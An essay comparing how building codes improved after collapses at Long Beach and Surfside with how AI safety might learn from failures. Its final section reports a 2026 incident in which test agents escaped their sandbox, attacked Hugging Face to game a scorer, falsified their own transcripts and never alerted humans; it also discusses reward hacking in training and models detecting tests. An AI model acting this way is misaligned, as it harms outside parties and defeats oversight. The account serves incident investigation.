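# Building codes revised after collapses, and whether AI safety can learn from failure in the same way

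## How structural codes work and what learning from a collapse requires

A structural code is a set of rules for designing and constructing buildings, such as how much wind a wall must withstand or how a beam must join a column. It becomes binding once a jurisdiction (in the United States, usually a state, county or city) adopts it. Engineers and officials have repeatedly revised these codes after buildings collapsed, and collapses are now rare. Some people hope that AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, can improve in the same way. Investigators would find out why a system failed, and a new rule would keep later systems from failing for the same reason. Whether this hope is reasonable depends partly on how the codes improved and partly on what kinds of failures AI is likely to have.

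### Margin, load path and progressive collapse

A structure's margin is the amount by which its strength exceeds the load its designers expect it to carry. If they expect a beam to carry 10 tonnes and it can hold 16, the margin is 6 tonnes. Engineers more often use a ratio called the safety factor, which Raizer and Elishakoff define in *Philosophies of Structural Safety and Reliability* (2022) as the largest load that does not cause failure divided by the load applied. The beam's safety factor is 1.6. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) points out that the practice looks strange in an age of computers, because engineers calculate loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add 50 to 100 percent. The addition covers what the calculation leaves out, such as weak concrete or a load nobody thought of.

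A load path is the chain of members (beams, studs and other structural parts) through which a load travels to the ground. *Coastal Construction and Continuous Load Paths* (2013), a guide by the US disaster agency FEMA, gives the example of wind pulling upward on the roof of a wooden house. The pull passes from the shingles to the roof deck, through nails to the roof framing, through metal anchors to the top of the wall, down the studs, and through bolts into the floor beams and the piles below. Most load-path failures that inspectors have seen after storms happened at the connections, not in the members.

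In a progressive collapse, the failure of one structural member spreads to parts that were initially undamaged. In 1968, a gas explosion in a single flat brought down a whole corner of Ronan Point, a London tower block. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency that investigates major building failures. Its *Workshops Address How to Avoid Progressive Collapse* dates American concern with the problem to the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City.

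### How a rule reaches a building site

Most American jurisdictions start with a model code, which a private or professional body writes for jurisdictions to adopt, and then tighten or loosen it to suit local hazards and budgets. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit, is the main author of model codes, and its International Building Code covers most new buildings. According to the ICC, a state adopts the code by passing a law or regulation that cites it by title and edition and prints only the state's own amendments in full.

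The model code leaves much of the engineering detail to standards. *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Foreman, Estrich and Lane, 2026) lists the main bodies that write them, including the American Concrete Institute and the American Institute of Steel Construction. An engineer designing a concrete column in Miami works from a Florida code, which is a modified version of the International Building Code. That model code refers to the concrete institute's standard for the rules on the column. Standards get their legal force from these references. The International Code Council notes that when a jurisdiction adopts the model code, the council's own standards become part of the local ordinance to the extent that the code refers to them.

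These layers change at different speeds. The International Code Council (ICC) revises the International Building Code every three years, and it scheduled 2024 to 2026 as one continuous cycle of work on the 2027 edition (ICC, 2023). The steel and concrete standards change only every five or six years. NIST's *Understanding Building Codes* describes the process. Anyone may propose a change to a standard. A committee of dozens or sometimes hundreds of volunteers debates the proposals and votes, and it must then answer every public comment. Its members are a balance of builders, manufacturers, officials and researchers, so that no group dominates. For the model code, about a dozen experts vote at a public hearing. After another round of comments, a much larger group, mostly building officials, casts the deciding votes. The new edition is typically published a year later. State and local lawmakers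 then take it up, and some remove requirements they consider too costly.

By the ordinary route, a decade can easily pass between a collapse and a binding rule. A finding that narrowly misses one edition of the concrete standard may wait six years for the next, then up to three more for a model code that refers to it. Jurisdictions often take years to adopt a new code, according to Foreman and colleagues. Five years after the collapse of Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment building in which 98 people died, its lessons are only beginning to reach the national codes. A legislature can move much faster, as California's did in 1933.

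### Long Beach, 1933

At 5:54 p.m. on 10 March 1933, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake shook Long Beach and the towns around it, south of Los Angeles. The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake in Southern California 90 Years Ago Changed the Way We Build* reports 120 deaths, almost all from the collapse of unreinforced masonry (walls of brick or stone with no steel inside). Other counts are slightly lower. According to the California Geological Survey's *The 1933 Long Beach Earthquake*, the shaking damaged 120 schools and destroyed 70. The schools were almost empty at that hour, and experts concluded that there would have been thousands of casualties if the earthquake had struck on a school morning.

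The brick walls could carry the weight above them with margin to spare, but they were not designed to resist a sideways push. Turner's *Seventy Years of the Riley Act* (2004) reprints the verdict of the coroner's inquest, which blamed poor mortar and bad workmanship but also designs that "took no account of horizontal forces". An engineer in the state architect's office reached a similar view of one school where a person had died. In an interview that Olson's *Legislative Politics and Seismic Safety* reproduces, the engineer recalled that a mob had gone out to lynch the school's building inspector. The inspector had done his job by following the plans, which made no provision for sideways forces.

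The governor signed the Field Act 30 days after the earthquake, putting the design and construction of public schools under state supervision. The Riley Act followed in May and covered most other new buildings. It required them to withstand a horizontal force of at least 2 percent of the design load or a wind pressure of 20 pounds per square foot, whichever put the building under more stress. A building with a design load of 1,000 tonnes had to resist a sideways push of at least 20 tonnes. The rule did not mention brick, but unreinforced masonry could not meet it, so California builders eventually stopped using the material. Turner calls the result an effective ban. Engineers now consider the 2 percent figure too low, but buildings from after 1933 did markedly better in later earthquakes. In the 1971 Sylmar earthquake, schools that strictly followed the Field Act suffered little beyond broken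 light fixtures and toppled furniture, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported.

Both laws applied only to new construction, and about 25,000 of the old brick buildings were still in use seventy years later, when Turner wrote. California did not order their reinforcement until 1986, according to PBS SoCal's *The Quake that Renamed California "Earthquake Country"*, and it left enforcement to local governments. In 2003, two women died in Paso Robles when a brick building from 1892 collapsed.

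The lesson was not new in 1933. An earthquake in the Owens Valley had exposed the weakness of unreinforced masonry in 1872. After another at Santa Barbara in 1925, engineers added earthquake provisions to a model code, but only as an optional appendix. Meanwhile, businessmen worried about property values tried to keep seismologists quiet. Olson concludes that it took two earthquakes, Santa Barbara and then Long Beach, to change state policy. Much of the engineering knowledge existed before the schools fell, and their collapse persuaded legislators to act on it.

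### What has to be true for failure to teach

According to NIST, codes improve when organisations study buildings that failed, or nearly failed, and write the lessons into the rules. A stronger claim is that codes improved mainly through the investigation of failures. Long Beach partly supports this, but there are other explanations for why buildings stay up. Potter, in *Why do so few buildings fall down?*, credits the simple, static nature of structures, generous safety factors, well-tested building systems and the licensing of engineers, along with the codes. If buildings stay up mainly because of those other factors, a field without them gets less from its investigations than structural engineering did. Engineers have also misread failures. Hamburger, in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, observes that some lessons from earthquakes were only partly true, and that engineers discovered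 this only after a later earthquake.

Suppose the claim holds for buildings. Whether AI safety can count on the same process then turns on four conditions.

Learning from a failure requires that it be bounded, meaning that its harm is limited and people can still investigate and correct what went wrong. A bounded failure can still be large. If the Long Beach schools had been full, the toll would have been appalling, but the legislature would still have met. After a terminal failure, those responsible can no longer correct anything. In a passage that Casnocha (2013) quotes in *Book Review*, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb similarly argues that errors that do not destroy a system help to prevent larger ones. His example, which he takes from the engineer Henry Petroski, is the *Titanic*. If it had not sunk, shipbuilders would have kept building larger liners, and the next disaster would have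 been worse.

Failures must also be independent enough that people can learn from one before the next happens. A plane crash does not bring down other planes, so investigators can ground or repair the rest of the fleet. Pearson, in notes on Taleb's book, contrasts this with banking, where "every bank crash makes the next one more likely". Buildings are somewhere in between. California's brick walls had a shared flaw, and those in Long Beach failed together. But the earthquake shook only one region. San Francisco's brick buildings had the same flaw and were still standing, so there was time to do something about them.

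Learning from a collapse also requires that the failures people see resemble the ones they fear. An earthquake near Inglewood in 1920, now estimated at close to magnitude 5, did little harm, and Californian experts took it as a sign that moderate earthquakes on local faults would cause only minor, localised damage. The Long Beach earthquake later proved them wrong. The corresponding problem in AI is transfer, or how far lessons from weaker or safer systems hold for stronger or more dangerous ones.

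Finally, people must correct a flaw faster than it spreads. The Riley Act stopped the supply of new brick buildings fairly quickly, so the number of flawed buildings did not keep growing. Correction has been slower for other technologies. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) notes that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took even longer. Even good evidence is not enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it as separate requirements, and argues that innovation puts the two in tension.

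Morone and Woodhouse had their own list of factors that make trial and error a poor guide, including errors that put billions of people at risk, irreversible harm and slow feedback. They found all three in environmental hazards, but also found that the United States had so far escaped the predicted catastrophes. They attribute this partly to regulators, who built in protections, erred on the side of caution in some cases, and tested in advance rather than simply waiting for errors. A technology can therefore fail the four conditions without ending in disaster, but something other than learning from failure has to keep it safe.

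People who doubt that advanced AI meets the conditions are mostly concerned with misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. If such a system were capable enough to keep people from shutting it down or retraining it, its failure could be terminal. The failure might not be independent either, because many users run copies of the same model, and a flaw in the model is in every copy, wherever it runs. Resemblance is in doubt because the *first critical try*, the first time an AI system able to cause a terminal failure runs in conditions where it could do so, may differ from every test before it. Models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Speed can both spread and limit the harm. A developer can release a flawed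 model to all its users in a day, but it can withdraw or alter a model that runs on its own computers just as fast, whereas building officials cannot get existing walls removed or strengthened that quickly.

The likelihood of such a failure remains unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether or how the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would lead to a loss of human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the tests so far, concludes that current and near-term models may have some of the relevant properties but that the evidence is still weak. It attributes this to immature testing and warns against taking weak evidence as a sign of low risk.

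## Establishing the cause of a collapse

An investigation of a collapse must establish where the failure began, how it spread, and why the structure was too weak to stop it. The Champlain Towers South investigation took five years, even though the investigators had wide legal powers, a great deal of wreckage and a mature science of concrete.

The building, in the beach town of Surfside near Miami, had 136 flats on 12 storeys and a penthouse. Its concrete floor slabs rested directly on columns. On the south side, a street-level slab carrying the pool deck and some parking formed the roof of the basement garage. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 24 June 2021, much of that slab fell into the garage, and a few minutes later the middle and east parts of the tower came down. There had been no storm or explosion. According to NIST (2026), the investigation was particularly difficult because the building had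 stood for 40 years and then collapsed for no apparent reason.

### The powers of the investigators

The *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) authorises NIST to send a team after any building failure that kills many people or could well have done so. Congress passed the act after the destruction of the World Trade Center, which also led NIST to recommend changes to the codes. NIST should set up and deploy the team within 48 hours if it can. Team members may enter the site, inspect design, construction and maintenance records, and remove pieces of the building for testing. NIST's director can summon witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country, and a court can enforce the summons. The team's work takes priority over that of other federal agencies, except in criminal cases and those investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which handles transport accidents.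 In August 2022, a year into the Surfside investigation, an amendment to the act (U.S. Code, *Title 15*) also gave the team priority over civil suits.

The act does not authorize NIST to make anyone adopt a code. NIST also may not decide who was at fault, and the U.S. Code's *Structural failures* section bars anyone from using any part of its report in a suit for damages. These limits probably make witnesses more willing to talk.

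### Evidence from a rescue site

The act forbids investigators to impede a rescue, and rescuers have to pull the wreckage apart. NIST staff reached Surfside within 48 hours, according to ENR's *NIST Transfers Champlain Towers Collapse Evidence to Local Police*. NIST and the Miami-Dade police wrote guidance for the rescuers on which parts of the building to set aside. NIST (2021) told its advisory committee that its engineers picked out evidence from a safe distance and agreed on a tagging system with the rescuers.

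Investigators also needed to know where each piece had been lying. RAPID, a facility that lends instruments to disaster researchers, scanned the pile with lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. RAPID's *Investigating the Champlain Towers Collapse* describes how operators worked around the clock, scanning every half hour and recording each layer as rescuers uncovered it. In Federal News Network's *Small team of federal investigators still investigating tragic Florida condo collapse*, a NIST official explained that some pieces still arrived without a known origin and the team had to work out where they belonged.

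The team secured more than 600 pieces. The police homicide bureau held them first, and NIST took custody in January 2022. NIST returned them in November 2024 after finishing its tests.

Other evidence could not be recovered. Investigators retrieved 25 hard drives from the site, hoping that one held the footage from the building's security cameras, but none was readable, according to Florida Construction News' *NIST transfers Champlain Towers collapse evidence to local police*. The as-built drawings, which record the building as constructed rather than as designed, could not be found either, so the team had to measure the broken concrete to learn where the steel lay.

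### Punching shear

When a slab rests directly on columns, it is weakest in the ring of concrete around each column. The load pushes the slab down while the column pushes up, so the slab bends around the column and diagonal cracks open inside it. If one of these cracks grows too wide, the concrete can no longer pass the load across it, and the slab breaks away from the column. Engineers call this punching shear, because the column seems to punch through the slab.

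Over a column, the top of the slab stretches, so builders place steel bars near the top to hold it together. The higher the bars lie, the stronger the connection. Engineers describe their position by the effective depth, which is the distance from the bars down to the underside of the slab. For an ordinary square column, the American concrete code has long used this formula for the load at which the slab punches through:

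strength = 4 × √f′c × b₀ × d

Here f′c is the compressive strength of the concrete in pounds per square inch, and d is the effective depth in inches. b₀ is the perimeter, in inches, of an imaginary square around the column, with each side d/2 from the column's face. The result is in pounds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a column is 16 inches square, the concrete has a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch, and the steel lies at an effective depth of 7.5 inches. Each side of the imaginary square is 23.5 inches, so the perimeter is 94 inches, and the formula gives the connection a strength of about 178,000 pounds. If the builders set the steel too low, at an effective depth of 6 inches, the perimeter shrinks to 88 inches and the connection's strength falls to about 134,000 pounds. Losing a fifth of the effective depth therefore reduces the strength by a quarter, and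 the mistake isn't visible in the finished slab.

Suppose further that the slab puts 110,000 pounds on each column. Both versions of the connection hold, with safety factors of about 1.6 and 1.2. Then one connection fails, and its load moves in equal parts to its four neighbours, so each has to carry 137,500 pounds. The properly built connections still hold, but the ones with low steel fail, and their loads move on to the next columns. Loads in a real slab do not divide so evenly, but the example shows how a modest loss of safety margin can let a local failure spread.

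### Testing two dozen explanations

The forensic engineer Abieyuwa Aghayere told the Miami Herald that investigators start by listing every possible cause. They then test the list against drawings, debris, soil samples and witnesses. At Surfside, the list had about two dozen scenarios for where and how the failure started.

NIST hired a design firm to check the original design against the codes of its day and current ones (NIST, 2026). The design failed both checks in many places. In some parts of the pool deck and the street-level parking, it provided less than half the strength the codes of its day required.

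The team then needed to know how much load the pool deck's connections could take in their actual condition. A university laboratory built eight full-scale copies, each a piece of column with a slab 10 feet 6 inches square around it. The concrete contained stone from the Miami-area source that had probably supplied the original. The laboratory corroded the top steel of some copies with salt water and electrodes to measure how much strength rust takes away. Eight hydraulic jacks then loaded each slab until it failed.

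To calculate the loads, the team built a detailed computer model of the deck. The team then compared the results with a failure limit based on its tests and on critical shear crack theory, which underlies the European rules on punching shear. In this theory, a connection's strength depends partly on how far the slab tilts near the column, so a slab that sags more can carry less. Where the calculated load and tilt reached the limit, the model predicted a failure.

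The analysis left six connections where the collapse could have begun, and photographs and witnesses helped narrow these to two. A photograph from early June 2021 showed a long crack in a planter wall near one of the columns, where a picture taken 14 months earlier had shown no damage. Also around early June, a gate beside the planter jammed because one side had sunk by less than half an inch. It jammed again a week before the collapse, when the drop was about an inch. In the garage below, old leaks in the ceiling dried up and water began to run down all four faces of the next column to the east. A witness thought the water was funnelling down that column.

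The team also investigated a popular suspicion that the construction of 87 Park, a luxury tower completed next door in 2019, had damaged Champlain Towers South. Builders had driven steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet from the basement wall of Champlain Towers South, and people inside had felt the shaking. The team took records from instruments near the wall, measured how quickly the ground absorbed vibration, and simulated the effect on the building. The vibrations at the critical connections were too weak to cause damage. Residents felt the shaking because people can sense vibrations far below the level that harms even a fragile structure. NIST also found that foundation failure, sinkholes, hurricanes, impacts, explosions and the roof work then under way had not contributed significantly to the collapse.

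### What failed, and why in 2021

According to NIST, the first connection most likely failed about three weeks before the collapse, and the second about one week before. The slab at these connections sank an inch or two but did not fall, because the surrounding slab carried the load to neighbouring columns. On 24 June the connections at those columns failed too. The deck fell section by section towards the tower and then tore away from it.

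When the deck broke away, it damaged two joints under columns that held up 13 storeys. The joints were already weak. Their concrete was weaker than that of the columns above and below, and they lacked most of the steel ties that would have kept the upright bars from buckling. The laboratory built two full-scale copies, put 650,000 pounds on each, and then broke off the part that represented the pool deck. The column began to drop. In the real building, the joints seem to have held for several minutes before they crushed, and a progressive collapse followed. NIST notes that the disastrous part of the failure would not have happened if it had stopped at the edge of the tower.

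The building's safety margins had been low since 1981. NIST attributes most of the weakness to the original design, which fell far short of the codes, and to builders who departed from the drawings. The top reinforcing bars in the pool deck lay under about 2 inches of concrete instead of the three-quarters of an inch shown in the drawings. At one column, two bars passed over the top in each direction instead of four. The building also had heavy planters that were not in the drawings, and a repair in the 1990s added sand and paving stones to a deck that was already too weak.

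None of this explains why the building stood until 2021. NIST found no event that set off the collapse and concluded that corrosion of the steel had most likely used up the remaining margin of safety. This is probably the least certain of the main findings, because the team recovered few bars from the most critical connections and had to rely on corroded bars from nearby and on laboratory tests. The team also cannot say in exactly what order the connections failed after the first two. The finding that the building was too weak from the start is more certain, because it comes from the drawings and from direct measurements of the steel.

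### Five years of waiting

The National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee's *NIST NCSTAC 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists reasons for the delay, including the pandemic, the extent of the destruction, safety restrictions at the site and the volume of evidence. ENR also mentions trouble with interviews, access to public records and staffing. NIST had expected the draft report in 2025, but it was delayed to 2026.

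NIST had not published its final report by late August 2026. Its agenda for a September meeting, *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee Meeting Fall 2026* (2026), listed the investigation as in progress. The 2002 act requires a public report within 90 days of the end of an investigation but sets no deadline for ending it. NIST will issue its recommendations for the codes with that report.

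The June findings did not satisfy victims' families, according to Scripps News' *Five years after Florida condo collapse, victims' families still seeking answers* (2026). Members of the public had already complained at the advisory committee's meetings about the delay and that NIST had not said who was responsible, though it has no power to do so. No trial examined the evidence in public either, because families and flat owners accepted a settlement of more than $1 billion in June 2022.

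Investigations on this scale are also expensive and rare. NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report* reports that the agency spent about $5.8 million on the Champlain Towers South investigation in the 2025 fiscal year alone. That year, NIST assessed 14 disasters and building failures and sent a preliminary mission to one, the Los Angeles wildfires. It decided against a full investigation of the fires because it lacked the resources. Private engineers investigate many other failures, but few have subpoena powers or the money to build and break full-scale copies.

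### What the collapse changed

Florida's legislature passed a first law in May 2022, four years before NIST's findings, and two more in 2023 and 2025. As Foreman and colleagues explain, condominium buildings of three or more storeys now need a structural inspection at 30 years of age, or at 25 if they are within three miles of the coast, and again every ten years. A 1975 rule had set the age at 40. Under the new law, Champlain Towers South would have had its first inspection in about 2006.

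The laws also require studies of whether an owners' association has saved enough for repairs. In 2018, an engineer's survey of Champlain Towers South found cracks and deterioration that needed structural repair. The association delayed the repairs, partly because it lacked the money and possibly because the owners did not see them as urgent.

National bodies are still drafting their responses. In September 2024, the International Code Council appointed a committee to write an inspection standard, ICC-1500, which may call for a visual assessment by a licensed professional every 10 to 15 years. The American Society of Civil Engineers is rewriting its guideline for assessing existing buildings, last updated in 1999, and hopes to publish the new version by 2028. Foreman and colleagues expect it to advise engineers on how to explain how urgent a repair is.

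These measures mainly target decay. An inspector can see cracks and rust stains, but not how deep the bars lie or how many are missing. The weakness that NIST considers most important could therefore go unnoticed through several inspections. Still, corrosion probably made the connections finally fail, so an earlier repair might have prevented the collapse even though the building was badly designed.

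Foreman and colleagues do not expect the findings to change ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's main code for designing new concrete buildings. The designers of Champlain Towers South used the 1977 edition, and the institute has since changed the provisions on punching shear, required details that help a damaged structure hold together, and added protection against salt. Foreman and colleagues wrote before NIST published its recommendations, so their prediction may turn out to be wrong.

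A collapse tests a rule only if the building followed it. In Long Beach, the school inspector had done his job by following the plans, but the plans made no provision for sideways forces, so the remedy was to change what plans had to contain. In Surfside, the design had, in some places, less than half the strength that the codes already required. A stricter code would have helped little if the designers had ignored it in the same way.

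It is more useful to ask why the mistakes weren't caught. Someone should have checked the design against the code, and someone should have inspected the bars before the concrete covered them. NIST found no records of whether the design engineer had approved the changes to the steel or whether inspectors had noticed them. Investigators can therefore describe the slab's defects quite precisely, but can say much less about how the mistakes got past the people who were supposed to catch them.

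NIST lists some limitations in the codes of the time among the causes, and the advisory committee wants guidance on keeping a collapse from spreading sideways through a building. But codes require large margins, so if a building collapses under its everyday load, somebody probably broke the rules. Engineers can learn a lot about mistakes from such collapses, but less about whether the required margins are the right size, because buildings that meet the code rarely come near their limits except in earthquakes and severe storms.

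### Learning from near misses

For about three weeks, the failure of the two connections in June 2021 was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People saw the cracked planter, the jammed gate and the water running down the column, but NIST's interviewers put these observations together only later. The advisory committee has asked NIST to discuss why people might have overlooked such signs and to help owners and residents recognise them.

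Near misses are far more common than collapses, but engineers who know about them often keep quiet, for example to protect a client's reputation or avoid a lawsuit. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), which began in Britain in 2005, tries to overcome this reluctance by keeping reports confidential. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence. An engineer who finds a dangerous design error, or reinforcing bars missing from a column, sends CROSS a report. Staff remove names and other details that would identify the project, a panel of experienced engineers adds comments, and CROSS publishes the result publicly. The scheme has since spread to the United States and Australasia.

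In 2018, part of the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed at a weekend. The building was empty, so no one died. The following year, the expert committee behind CROSS issued an alert to the profession about the roof's lightweight concrete planks, which were also used in many other public buildings.

The 2002 act protects NIST's informants more narrowly. NIST must keep volunteered safety information confidential if it does not directly concern the collapse under investigation and disclosing it would discourage others from coming forward.

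CROSS relies on voluntary reports, so it cannot measure how common a problem is. It has no power to demand records or order repairs. Because it removes identifying details, its published reports cannot warn the people inside a particular building, and it works too slowly to help a building that is three weeks from collapse. Even a direct warning may not be enough. The owners of Champlain Towers South had been told in the 2018 survey that their building needed structural repairs, but most of that work was still undone when the tower fell.

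## Establishing the cause of an AI failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. Outside researchers began investigating on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and published their findings on 26 August. Their investigation went through much the same stages as the one at Surfside, but they had far weaker powers and, in some respects, much better evidence.

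### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, an unreleased research model and the now publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, could break into computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each describe a weakness in a piece of software. An agent has to use that weakness to reach a secret string of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards it builds into its products, because those would have hidden what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

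Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The discussions began on 8 July, when agents stuck on such tasks started leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had set up for a different purpose. They soon found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI noticing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI, as a customer, asked it the next day whether the intruder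 had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board in May. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the internal service broke down, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. Nobody put the signs together in time, much as at Surfside, where different people saw the jammed gate and the cracked planter.

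### The terms of the investigation

NIST investigated Surfside under an act of Congress. The Hugging Face investigators worked under an agreement with OpenAI, the company they were investigating. Two of them came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

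The agreement set seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added one about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised more of its own systems after that. The agreement left out several matters that would be central to a collapse investigation, such as how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI responded, and how training produced the behaviour.

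OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators were free to describe the terms of their work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, a concern NIST did not have at Surfside because it did not need an invitation. They say this concern affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing the report, although they stand by their conclusions.

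### Rebuilding the record

At Surfside, the security footage was lost and engineers had to work out where pieces of concrete had come from. AI agents can leave a much fuller record. Each agent has a transcript of its actions and their results. In this case the transcripts also included the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which has no equivalent in the wreckage of a building.

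Getting the complete record still took three visits. On the first, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

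For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the incident. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and this time traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They concluded that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would have left them with less than a third of the evidence and no good way to know how much was missing.

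The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so nobody could read everything. Wijk and colleagues therefore handed most of the analysis to other AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators call these agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

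GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company might have reduced that risk, though it could still have made honest mistakes.

The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set, contain false entries, which misreport an action or its result. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. More skilful falsification would have been harder to detect, so the 7 percent is best read as a minimum. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it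 handed over, unless its monitors read a different log. Rubble can also mislead an engineer, but AI agents can alter the record of their own failure, so a developer would need to keep a copy where its agents cannot reach it.

### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were fairly well organised. Some assigned work to others, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

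Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said the goal was to steal test solutions. But within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

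A motive here is a reason that an agent wrote in its chain of thought. The analysis agents sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. When the analysis agents picked one main motive for each agent, it was interest in the scorer for about 60 percent and in solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

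OpenAI, which had access to the same agents, describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. The investigators' explanation seems better because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. Even so, the two teams disagreed about the motive despite having much the same evidence, including the agents' own reasoning.

There is less doubt that the agents knew they were overstepping. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, and in the cases the investigators saw, they falsified their records to fool the scorer.

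### From the test conditions to the training

The immediate causes are fairly clear. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, large budgets allowed some of them to keep trying for days, and a shared service let them find each other. But none of this explains why a model with an impossible task would attack another company's computers when it could have given up or reported the problem. Similarly, corrosion probably explains when the Surfside building collapsed but not why it was weak in the first place. For an AI model, investigators should look for the deeper cause in its training.

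The agreement kept Wijk and colleagues from investigating the training, so the only account of it comes from OpenAI. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time anyway and received its reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

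Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during training. OpenAI believes the behaviour developed from legitimate exercises that taught models to work together through an official tool.

This account is plausible, but a rise during training does not show which part of the training was responsible. A stronger test is an ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. NIST did something comparable when it corroded some of its slab copies and not others. AI researchers should have an advantage over NIST, because they can copy a model exactly and put it in the same situation hundreds of times. But retraining a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so full ablations may remain rare, and researchers may have to use smaller models or shorter stages of training instead.

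After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. This result suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, which may point to a remedy, but it does not explain where the tendency came from.

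The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution after it had attacked another company, but it prevented the most direct experiments. NIST would have been in a similar position if it had received the drawings and photographs of the pool deck but none of the concrete.

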